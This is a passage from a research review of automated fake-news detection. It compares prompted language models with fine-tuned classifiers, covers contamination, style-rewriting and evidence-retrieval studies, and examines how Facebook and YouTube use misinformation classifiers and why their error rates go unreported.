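The strongest evidence for language models comes from Dell'Oglio and colleagues, who prompted three models without examples. The table compares their median F1 scores with those of DeBERTa, the trained classifier that did best on familiar data.

| Model | In-domain | Cross-dataset | Mixed training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
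| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama3-8B, prompted | 0.74 | 0.745 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Zephyr-7B, prompted | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.62 | 0.615 |

The prompted models score about the same on the in-domain and cross-dataset tests almost automatically, because they have no training set and the test items are nearly the same. The level of their scores is more informative. On datasets left out of DeBERTa's training, Qwen3-32B scored 14 points higher than DeBERTa on average, with a standard error of about 6 points. It did better on seven of the ten datasets, with the largest gap on the one about Islamic issues (0.92 compared with 0.44). Two of the three exceptions, FakeVsSatire and Horne, count satire as real, which a model could not have learned without seeing their labels.

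Qwen3-32B's scores still vary widely across datasets. In the in-domain test, they ranged from 0.48 on news about the war in Syria to 0.94 on Islamic issues. A platform facing a new topic would not know in advance how well the model would perform.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt can make a model partly dependent on a dataset again. Llama3-8B's score on ISOT rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with a few examples from ISOT itself, but fell from 0.74 to 0.63 with examples from the other nine datasets. A few Reuters articles may be enough for the model to recognise what ISOT labels "real". Examples from other datasets sometimes help, as they did on PolitiFact, where they raised the same model's score from 0.54 to 0.73.

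Dell'Oglio and colleagues also tried choosing the six most similar training items as examples for each test item. This helped Zephyr-7B most, raising its score on the pooled test set from 0.55 to 0.71, but it lowered Llama3-8B's score on Horne from 0.64 to 0.52. The method also needs similar labelled items, which a new topic lacks.

### A poor result on publisher ratings

Verhoeven and colleagues found that a language model did worse than a trained classifier, even when the classifier was tested on unfamiliar data. They used Llama-3-8B to judge the reliability of articles in misinfo-general, giving it up to 512 tokens (word fragments) of text. Its MCC was 0.25, while the fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.46 on familiar years and 0.33 on other years. Llama was also slower, taking about 70 hours on one graphics processor to classify the whole collection, while training and testing each DeBERTa model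 took about 12.5 hours.

These results conflict less with Dell'Oglio and colleagues' than they appear to, because the classifiers' training data matched the test data to different degrees. On misinfo-general, DeBERTa was trained on hundreds of thousands of articles labeled with the same kind of publisher rating that the test used. In Dell'Oglio and colleagues' leave-one-dataset-out test, it was trained on nine datasets and tested on a tenth with its own labeling rules. A trained classifier seems to outperform a prompted model when its training labels match the task, but to do worse when they don't.

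Llama-3-8B's score of 0.25 shows that it predicted publishers' ratings poorly, but does not measure how well it recognised false articles, because even a perfect detector of false articles can score badly against publisher ratings. Most articles in misinfo-general have probably never been fact-checked, so the model could not have remembered a verdict on them.

### Whether the models remember the answers

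The ten datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues used all cover events between 2007 and 2021, before the language models were trained, so the models' training data may include the stories. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this. They suggest that the effect was limited because examples from the wrong domain lowered some scores, but such examples could also lower the scores of a model that had memorized the answers.

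Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, tried to measure how much this kind of contamination matters. They built an evaluation with three parts:

- Hand-written stories. The researchers wrote 100 real and 100 fake stories in the style of recent PolitiFact items and calculated the model's F1.
- Live claims. Software collected posts on trending topics from X every six hours for a week, and a language model turned them into claims. The tested model judged each claim with the help of web pages from a Google search, before the researchers had the verdicts that would serve as labels. The score is the share of correct verdicts multiplied by the share of answers that cited at least three sources.
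- Changed names. The researchers replaced real people and organisations in LIAR2, an enlarged version of LIAR, with invented ones, and calculated the change in accuracy. A large fall suggests that the model had relied on what it remembered about the names.

They then deliberately contaminated gpt-4o-mini by fine-tuning it on material from the tests. The table shows its scores after the heaviest contamination of each kind.

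| Extra training material | Hand-written stories | Live claims | Accuracy change with new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.62 | +0.03 |
| Articles on similar themes | 0.42 | 0.57 | +0.02 |
| Test items without labels | 0.47 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| Test items with labels | 0.52 | 0.85 | −0.18 |

Xu and Yan state that contamination inflates performance by up to 23 per cent, but the rise, from 0.62 to 0.85, is 23 percentage points. It comes from a simulated worst case in which the model had just trained on the test items with their labels, whereas general training might include an item once among trillions of other words. When the model trained on the items without their labels, the gain was only 6 points.

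Memory probably explains only part of the 23 points. At 10 per cent contamination, the live-claims score had already risen 11 points, to 0.73. If this means that the model saw a tenth of the test items, remembering all of them perfectly could have added at most about 4 points (0.10 × 0.38), and the other 7 must have come from something more general, such as learning how the test's makers phrase and label claims. A classifier trained on a dataset gains the same kind of advantage on its in-domain test.

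Changing the names revealed less contamination in the 17 models that Xu and Yan had not altered than in the one they had deliberately contaminated, which lost 18 points of accuracy. The effect on the 17 ranged from a loss of 10 points, for Llama-3-70B, to a gain of 3. This is mildly reassuring about LIAR2, though a model might still remember a debunked story from its other details after the names are changed.

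### Restyled text and misleading confidence

A platform could tolerate a model's mistakes if its confidence were low whenever it was likely to be wrong, because people could review those cases. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It used articles from PolitiFact, GossipCop and a collection called LUN, and the four restyled test sets from the SheepDog paper. In those sets, a language model had rewritten fake stories in the style of CNN or the *New York Times*, and true ones in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*.

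Confidence here means the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.8. To measure this, Singh and colleagues sorted the verdicts into ten equal bands of confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |accuracy in band m − average confidence in band m|

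where n_m is the number of verdicts in band m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 57 are right, and 40 with an average confidence of 0.75, of which 26 are right. The gaps are 0 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. If the model instead gave all 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 and got 40 right, the ECE would be 0.55.

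On the original LUN articles, Llama-3-8B was 87 per cent accurate and had an ECE of 0.016. Restyling the articles lowered its accuracy to about 49 per cent, averaged over the four restyled sets, and raised its ECE to about 0.34. If the model was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence fell only from about 0.87 to 0.82. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on the most damaging restyled set was between 31 and 41 per cent, significantly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

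Singh and colleagues also examined how the model's verdict forms. A language model passes its numerical representation of the text through a stack of layers, then converts the result into probabilities for the next word. The researchers applied this conversion after every layer, a technique known as the logit lens, to see what the model would have answered had it stopped there. On original articles, the answer emerged around layer 22 of 32. Confidence then rose above accuracy for a few layers before the last layers brought it back down. On restyled articles, accuracy stalled at or below chance in the upper layers, and confidence stayed high instead of coming back down.

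The attack rewrote true stories as well as false ones, so scores below chance do not show that false stories easily got past the models. On LUN, Llama-3-8B was about 37 per cent accurate when true stories imitated the *National Enquirer* and 59 per cent when they imitated *The Sun*, whichever newspaper the fake stories imitated. If half of the articles were true, this 22-point difference in overall accuracy means a 44-point difference on the true ones. Much of the loss of accuracy therefore came from true stories rewritten in tabloid style. The rewriting may also have made some of these stories partly false.

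A separate comparison supports this reading. Rewriting all articles in an objective or neutral tone raised the ECE by at most 0.10, while a sensational or emotional tone raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. Sober prose may therefore help false stories pass as true less than the below-chance scores suggest, and true stories written in a sensational style may be at greater risk of being misjudged. Wan and colleagues' reversed-cue tests, in which Llama 3 lost only a few points, also suggest that the effect depends heavily on the kind of rewriting. Singh and colleagues caution that sensational rewrites might make the models worse at any task, not just at judging truth. They propose testing this by asking the models about the topic of the same rewritten articles.

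### Detecting falsehood from a model's activations

A language model might contain information about whether a claim is true without using it in its answer. In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tried to extract this information from the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text.

They added a question to each claim, asking whether it was true or false, and completed it in two ways, once with the answer "true" and once with "false". They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations at the last token. At a given layer, the "falsehood direction" is

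v = (average activation with "true") − (average activation with "false")

Both versions contain the same claim, so its topic and length cancel out. The researchers also varied whether A or B stood for "true", so that the direction would not simply reflect the letter.

To judge a new claim, they ran it through the model without the question and calculated its position along v. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for "true" and (0, 5) for "false". Then v is the difference between them, (3, −4), which becomes (0.6, −0.8) when scaled to length 1. A claim with the activation (2, −1) is at position 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × (−0.8) = 2.0, and one with the activation (1, 3) is at −1.8. They trained a small neural network on labelled claims to learn which positions went with false ones, and left the language model unchanged.

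Barcelos and colleagues used 200 labelled claims per dataset to build the detector and choose the best layer, and 100 more to test it. The method usually beat prompting, especially with small models, on LIAR and on FACTors, a collection of claims from 39 fact-checking organisations. With Gemma-3-4B, for example, accuracy on FACTors rose from 57 to 79 per cent. The method had no consistent advantage on AVeriTeC, a set of claims whose labels depend on evidence from the web.

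The direction transferred only partly to other datasets. Accuracy on FACTors was up to 20 per cent lower, in relative terms, with directions from AVeriTeC than with directions from FACTors itself. A loss of that size would reduce Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on FACTors from 77 per cent to about 62 per cent. Transfer between FACTors and LIAR lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent. Each test had only 100 claims, so an accuracy of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points, and the smaller losses may be partly due to chance.

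These losses are modest compared with those of the trained classifiers, but the comparison overstates the method's advantage. Barcelos and colleagues describe moving the direction from one dataset to another, but if they retrained the small network on the new dataset, the detector still benefited from new labels. The method also gives up the main advantage of prompting, because each detector learns from a dataset's labels and can learn their quirks.

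### Checking claims against evidence

A retrieval-based system classifies the evidence it finds as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient. The simplest searches rank documents by the words they share with the claim, for example with TF-IDF weights. More complex ones compare numerical representations of meaning, so they can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction".

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four datasets. These were AVeriTeC, SciFact (scientific claims written by experts), ClimateCheck (social-media posts about climate, to be checked against 394,269 scientific abstracts), and ClimateFEVER (climate claims paired with Wikipedia text). The models included simple word-counters, two versions of Llama 3.1, and the winner (AIC CTU) and runner-up (SANCTUARY) of a 2025 competition based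 on AVeriTeC.

The competition systems did not transfer reliably. SANCTUARY was the best system on SciFact, with an F1 of 0.70 averaged over the classes, but it scored only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, close to what random guessing gives with three classes. On AVeriTeC, AIC CTU beat SANCTUARY on the competition's own measure of evidence quality (0.54 compared with 0.22), but it lost on the other three datasets and scored zero on ClimateCheck.

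Poor search results explain much of the loss. On SciFact, AIC CTU's first five results contained 73 per cent of the relevant documents on average, but on ClimateCheck they contained only 10 per cent. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the search results with evidence that human annotators had selected, the models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

Irrelevant evidence can be worse than none. On ClimateCheck, giving the Llama models search results lowered their accuracy. Suppose that a model is right 60 per cent of the time without evidence, 80 per cent with good evidence and 50 per cent with irrelevant evidence. If the search succeeds for a share r of the claims, accuracy with retrieval is

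0.8r + 0.5(1 − r)

which exceeds 0.6 only if r is above one third. By this rough standard, a search as good as AIC CTU's on SciFact would help, and one as poor as its search on ClimateCheck would do harm.

Longformer, a fine-tuned encoder that saw only the claims and no evidence, was the most accurate model on ClimateCheck, at 62 per cent. It had been trained on claims from ClimateCheck, so its result doesn't show that trained classifiers do better in general. Usmanova and colleagues take its success as a sign that some labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims. A system developed for another dataset had no chance to learn those patterns.

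### Missing and planted evidence

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models while evidence is still scarce, using 737 news events from November 2025. The language model o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about these events, and people checked the claims against the evidence. The tested models received only the evidence available three days before the event's headline date, on that date, or three days after it.

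The test labels each claim with its final verdict (real, fake or ambiguous) and with what a careful person could have concluded from the evidence available at the time. A claim that later proved true may therefore count as "ambiguous" three days earlier. Xu and colleagues tested 22 language models. When there was little early evidence, the models did worse at predicting the final verdict, but the more capable ones often correctly classed the evidence as inconclusive. Qwen3-235B had the best overall score, 72.4 per cent.

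A model that always answered "ambiguous" would also score well on the early evidence, because that was the correct answer for 84 per cent of the claims. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate F1 averaged over the three classes, and such a model would score only about 0.30 on that measure.

Planted evidence is a different threat, because the system finds plenty of material and all of it may agree. A retrieval system that uses a claim's wording as its search query could find unreliable pages, as Aslett and colleagues' participants did when they searched for a false article's headline. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, a misleading passage could push several copies of a model towards the same wrong answer, which suggests that consulting more copies is not a dependable remedy. Neither *LiveFact* nor Usmanova and colleagues' comparison planted false documents, so their scores don't show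 how well the systems would resist them.

### Newer models and human labels

Most of these results come from small or old models. Llama-3-8B, which appears in several of the experiments, scored 0.33 on Xu and Yan's hand-written stories, while o1-preview, a much stronger model from 2024, scored 0.72. The weaknesses of a small model may therefore be poor evidence of what larger ones can do.

*Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) includes newer models. It tests how often they recognise fake news that language models wrote using different strategies. These are the detection rates in one of its settings:

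| How the fake story was made | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, from a simple prompt | 10% | 73% | 82% |
| By expanding a false statement | 29% | 87% | 92% |
| By slightly misrepresenting facts | 2% | 49% | 55% |
| By inventing context | 2% | 60% | 67% |
| By imitating a style | 12% | 62% | 67% |

The improvement is very large, although the models still miss about half of the stories that distort a few facts. Some of the improvement may come only from flagging more stories, whether true or false, since these rates leave out true stories that the models wrongly flagged.

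Progress is much harder to see in *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which tested 21 language models on Reddit posts about cancer. Without examples, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.885, weighted by class size, and the much older GPT-4o had 0.888. With two examples, GPT-5.5 reached 0.896, the best result in the study. Older models may already know enough about cancer to judge such posts. The best models may also have all reached the highest score the labels allow.

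Prompting a large language model to classify posts avoids training it on human labels, but researchers still use those labels to measure its accuracy. When a label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. If 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, a model that classified every post correctly would score only 90 per cent, and a model that shared the annotators' mistakes could score higher.

There appear to be no published results for the strongest models of autumn 2026 on a range of misinformation datasets. The available tests of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 each cover one kind of material, so they can't show whether these models keep their accuracy when the topic, source and labelling rules change.

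### An experiment with news that no model has read

A decisive test would use stories published after all the tested models had finished training. Researchers would freeze the models, collect the stories as they appeared, and wait for evidence, such as court records, to establish which were false. The stories would need to cover several topics and many publishers, and the models should include both small ones and the strongest available.

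The same models would also classify older stories. A lower score on the new stories could mean either that a model had memorized the old ones in training or that the new ones were harder. A model trained before either set was published could help separate these explanations. Suppose a recent model scored 0.85 on the old stories and 0.75 on the new ones, while the earlier model scored 0.70 and 0.68. About two points of the recent model's ten-point drop would then seem to come from the new stories being harder, and the other eight would probably come from its exposure to the old ones.

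Researchers would test each model on the new stories under four conditions: without evidence, with the search results available on the day, with the relevant pages removed from those results, and with planted pages that support the false stories. "Can't tell" should be an allowed answer. Researchers would also rewrite the false stories in the style of a respected newspaper and leave the true ones unchanged, as a real evader would. They would report missed falsehoods and false alarms separately.

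The test would compare language models that use ordinary search results with an encoder trained on broad, recent news. If the language models clearly beat the encoder on nearly every topic, and became less confident when the evidence was missing or planted, they would have avoided most of the problem. If they beat it only on old stories, their advantage would come largely from memorization. If they did well until somebody planted a few pages in the search results, writers could still fool a platform that used them, but by publishing more instead of changing their style.

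## Performance on live platforms

Most experiments score a classifier's verdicts as if they were final. Large platforms have described narrower uses, such as choosing posts for fact-checkers, finding copies of posts that fact-checkers have already rated, and showing doubtful material to fewer people. Wrongly picking a post for review takes up some of a fact-checker's time, but demoting an accurate post loses its author readers.

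### How Facebook uses fact-checkers' ratings

Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016. According to its *How People Help Fight False News* (2018), it used a classifier in the United States to estimate how likely a fact-checker was to call a post false, then used the estimate to decide whether to send the post to fact-checkers. The inputs included whether the page sharing the post had spread false news before, whether readers' comments expressed disbelief, and whether users had reported the post. By the end of 2018, machine learning was the main way Facebook found potentially false news for fact-checkers, according to its *Responding to The Guardian* (2018). Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) reported that a "false" rating reduced an article's future views by more than 80 per cent on average.

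Most classifiers in published experiments use only the text. Sharing patterns, comments and user reports may hold up better on a new topic, but they take time to accumulate. Readers who believe a hoax also have no reason to report it.

Once a fact-checker has rated an item, other software looks for copies. A French fact-checker debunked the claim that pricking a stroke victim's finger with a needle could save their life. Facebook's *Seeing the Truth* (2018) reports that the company then found more than 1,400 links repeating it on over 20 domains. Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) reports that in April 2020, around 7,500 fact-checking articles led to warning labels on about 50 million posts about COVID-19, or some 6,700 posts per article.

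Matching a post to one that has already been checked is easier than judging whether it is true, and a new topic causes less trouble once somebody has checked the first copy. Matching can still fail because a small edit can make a false statement true. In Facebook's example, an image looks almost the same as a false one, but its banner doesn't contain the false claim. Meta therefore labels exact and nearly exact copies, but generally not posts that make a similar claim in different words, according to its *How fact-checking works*, last updated in April 2025.

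Outside the United States, Meta may temporarily demote posts that its software predicts are misinformation, before any fact-checker has seen them. The classifier's mistakes then affect users directly, at least until a fact-checker reviews the posts.

### How YouTube trains its models on evaluators' judgements

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. The videos remain available and may still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

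According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, outside evaluators label videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions per video. For some subjects YouTube requires experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments. YouTube trains models on the evaluators' consensus and uses those models to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

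For these labels, evaluators consider whether a video is insensitive, intolerant or potentially harmful as well as whether it is false, according to a later post by YouTube. For a separate score of how authoritative a video is, they consider the reputation of the speaker and the channel. A model that learns to recognise reputable channels is therefore partly doing what YouTube wants, but it would be using a shortcut in a test of whether individual stories are true.

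YouTube reported a 70 per cent drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The drop followed more than 30 changes to the recommendation system, so it doesn't measure the effect of the classifier alone. The figure also depends on how YouTube identified the videos it counted, which YouTube's post does not explain. Suppose people watch 100 hours of such videos, and the classifier recognises the videos that account for 50 of those hours. If demotion cuts those 50 hours to 15 and the other 50 stay the same, a company that counts only what its classifier recognises would report a 70 per cent drop, although total viewing fell by 35 per cent.

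YouTube acknowledged in *Inside Responsibility*, from February 2022, that new topics are a problem for its systems. Old conspiracy theories, such as those about the moon landing, had left an archive of videos to train them on, but new stories provide fewer examples. YouTube was therefore looking to use more specialised classifiers, keywords in more languages and regional analysts to find stories that its main classifier missed. It did not disclose how many such stories there were.

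### Why most flagged posts can be true

YouTube said that borderline content made up "a fraction of 1%" of what Americans watched on the platform in 2019. The figure is a share of viewing rather than of videos, but it suggests that the content a classifier is meant to detect can be very rare on a live platform.

In a hypothetical feed of 100,000 posts, of which 1 per cent are false, a classifier with a recall of 90 per cent catches 900 of the 1,000 false posts. If it also flags 5 per cent of the true posts, it produces 4,950 false alarms, so its precision is 900/5,850, or 15 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false posts, the same classifier would have a precision of 95 per cent.

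Now suppose that a distribution shift lowers recall to 60 per cent and raises the false-alarm rate to 15 per cent.

| | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Precision on the feed | Precision on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 95% |
| After the shift | 600 | 14,850 | 4% | 80% |

A precision of 80 per cent on the balanced test might look acceptable, but on the feed only one in 26 flagged posts contains a false claim.

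The odds that a flagged post is false equal the odds that any post is false, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. On this feed the odds for any post are 1 to 99, so the ratio must reach 99 for half of the flagged posts to be false. It is 18 before the shift and 4 after it. With a recall of 90 per cent, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9 per cent. That improvement would raise its precision on the balanced test only from 95 to 99 per cent, so scores on a balanced benchmark barely reflect the change that matters most on a live platform.

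A platform can avoid setting a threshold by sending fact-checkers as many of the highest-scoring posts as they have time to read. This helps with the problem in the audit of ISOT, where a badly placed threshold caused much of the loss on new topics. But a single queue for all topics can still fail. For example, false posts on familiar topics might score 0.8 and true ones 0.5, while false posts on a new topic score 0.4 and true ones 0.25. The classifier ranks the posts within each topic perfectly, but it places every false post on the new topic below every true post on the familiar ones, so fact-checkers who start at the top may never reach the new topic.

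### Missing error rates

None of the company posts described here reports precision or recall for the classifiers that identify likely misinformation. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) claims "a very high degree of precision" for its image-matching software but gives no figure. The posts also don't compare accuracy on new and familiar topics.

Facebook could have calculated the precision of its review queue with little extra work, since fact-checkers rated posts from it. Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to look for false posts that the classifier missed. In the invented feed before the shift, the 94,150 unflagged posts contain 100 false ones. Fact-checkers who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find one false post, and would have to read about 28,000 to find 30. A platform could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from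 posts with fairly high scores and correcting for this in the calculation, but it would still need to check some low-scoring posts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by language. The Act counts demotion as moderation, so the requirement covers demoted posts as well as deleted ones.

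These figures are useful for judging misinformation classifiers only if a platform reports misinformation separately. Suppose a platform's software makes 990,000 decisions about spam, 1 per cent of them wrong, and 10,000 decisions about misinformation, 60 per cent of them wrong. The combined error rate is 1.6 per cent. An error rate based on successful appeals is also incomplete, because it includes only the mistakes that users challenged and leaves out every false post that the software never flagged.

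### Why research tasks differ from platforms' needs

Outside researchers can examine published classifiers more easily than the ones platforms use. Xiao and Mayer surveyed 248 papers from 2009 to 2024, studied the data and methods of 87 in detail, and chose three to replicate. They conclude that the tasks in these papers are often fairly different from the problems platforms face.

Many papers on checking single claims cite slow human fact-checking as a reason for automation, but only one of the methods had results from a real-time test. Systems that rely on known facts or sharing patterns have the least information available when news is breaking.

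The test data also tend to be too easy. Among the papers on whole articles, 42 per cent trained and tested their classifiers on the same topic. Two of the papers on classifying websites tested their methods live, and both reported a significant drop in performance. Xiao and Mayer think the most likely reason is that most websites carry no news, whereas the experimental datasets consisted largely of news sites. In the training data for one of the two, all the real news sites were still active but only 34 per cent of the misinformation sites were, so the classifier may have learned to recognise abandoned websites.

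Xiao and Mayer replicated a neural network that Nasir and colleagues had trained on ISOT, and reproduced its accuracy of 99.5 per cent on that dataset. They then tested it on 100 genuine articles from the *New York Times* and 100 from Reuters, all collected in May 2023. The network classified 67 per cent of the *Times* articles as true and only 73 per cent of the Reuters articles, even though Reuters had supplied all of its real training examples. The new texts were excerpts of 100 to 300 words, shorter than a typical ISOT article, so their later date may not be the only reason for the drop in accuracy.

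They then made half of the articles in each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics. Accuracy was 51 per cent on the Reuters set and 49 per cent on the *Times* set, about the same as for a classifier whose output was unaffected by the changes. If a classifier labels 73 per cent of articles true whatever their content, it correctly classifies 73 per cent of the true half and 27 per cent of the false half, for an overall accuracy of 50 per cent.

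The second replication tested TrollMagnifier, which looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. Xiao and Mayer reproduced the published results, but found that most of its six measures were no better than chance on their own. The only consistently useful measure was based on comments on posts where known trolls had also commented. To use the method for a new task, people must first compile a list of known trolls. The third replication found that the performance of a system for rating whole news sites depended mostly on the sites' text, although the system also used other information about them.

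These results are strong evidence against deploying the published classifiers unchanged, but weaker evidence about the platforms' own systems, which can use private signals and which Xiao and Mayer could not test. They do cite one insider, a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, who wrote in October 2023 that no available automated solution worked across different kinds of misinformation. They selected papers for their review largely by citation count and left a fuller discussion of language models to future work.

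Verhoeven and colleagues quote Xiao and Mayer's conclusion to support their case for the misinfo-general dataset. But the dataset contains only news articles, so it can't reproduce a feed in which most posts contain no news, or show how a classifier performs when false posts are rare.

### Fewer fresh labels from fact-checkers

Classifiers need recent labels to keep up with the news, and Meta has ended one source of them. In January 2025, it announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and move to Community Notes, a system like X's. By April 2025, it was introducing the notes there and planned to improve them before expanding to other countries, where it continued to work with fact-checkers. In August 2026, under Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, a fact-checker's "false" rating still led to demotion only for posts outside the United States.

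The classifier that Facebook described in 2018 predicted how a fact-checker would rate a post. Without new ratings of American posts, such a model would have to rely on old American examples or newer ones from other countries, and both differ from current American posts. Organisations such as PolitiFact can still publish verdicts on their own sites, but somebody would have to match those verdicts to posts before a model could train on them.

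Community Notes can't simply replace the missing ratings, because a post without a visible note may still be false. If notes appear on 100 of 1,000 false posts and a developer counts all other posts as true, a classifier that flags exactly those 1,000 will seem to have a precision of 10 per cent. Using the same labels for training would train a model to classify the other 900 as true.

YouTube's supply of labels appears to have changed less. Outside evaluators were still providing feedback to train and test its systems as of September 2025, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*. However, YouTube dropped its separate rules on COVID-19 misinformation in December 2024, though it still limits the reach of borderline content, according to Creator Handbook's *youtube revises misinformation policy and considers reinstating banned creators*. A classifier trained to enforce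 the old rules would now be out of date. The evaluators work separately from the people who enforce the rules, so their labels for borderline content need not have changed.

The review queue also limits which labels a platform collects. If fact-checkers see only posts that score highly, a classifier that gives low scores to a new kind of falsehood gets no labeled examples of it to learn from. Facebook's fact-checkers could also choose stories themselves, which gave the company labels for some stories its classifier had not selected. Regularly adding a few random posts to the queue would help too, though most of them would be true.

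### Whether an imperfect classifier still helps fact-checkers

*How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors* argues for using classifiers as filters, because even models that make mistakes can remove many of the stories that people would otherwise have to check. The invented feed shows how large the benefit could be. The table assumes 30 minutes per post, the most that Allen and colleagues allowed their fact-checkers for an article.

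| How fact-checkers get their posts | Posts read per false one found | Hours per false one found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 50 |
| From the classifier, before the shift | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| From the classifier, after the shift | 26 | 13 |

Even after the shift, fact-checkers find false posts about four times as fast as they would by reading at random.

Reading posts at random is a low standard, though, because a platform could instead sort them by the number of user reports or by how many people have seen them. If one in ten heavily reported posts were false, fact-checkers would find false posts faster from user reports than from the classifier after the shift. The table also leaves out the false posts that the filter misses. Fact-checkers who read every flagged post would still miss 100 of the 1,000 false posts before the shift and 400 after it. If most of those 400 were about a new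 event, the filter would be missing the posts that most need a quick check.

A platform could test its classifier by dividing its fact-checkers' time at random between three queues: one ordered by the classifier, one ordered by user reports, and one of randomly chosen posts. The fact-checkers should not know which queue a post came from. For each queue, the platform would publish how many false posts the fact-checkers found per hour and how many people had already seen each post. It would report results separately for posts about events less than a week old. The random queue would also give a rough estimate of how common false posts are.

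If the classifier's queue turned up more false posts per hour than user reports did, including on new events, it would be worth keeping even at a precision of 4 per cent. If it did better only on familiar topics, the platform could keep it for those and let fact-checkers choose which posts about new events to check.
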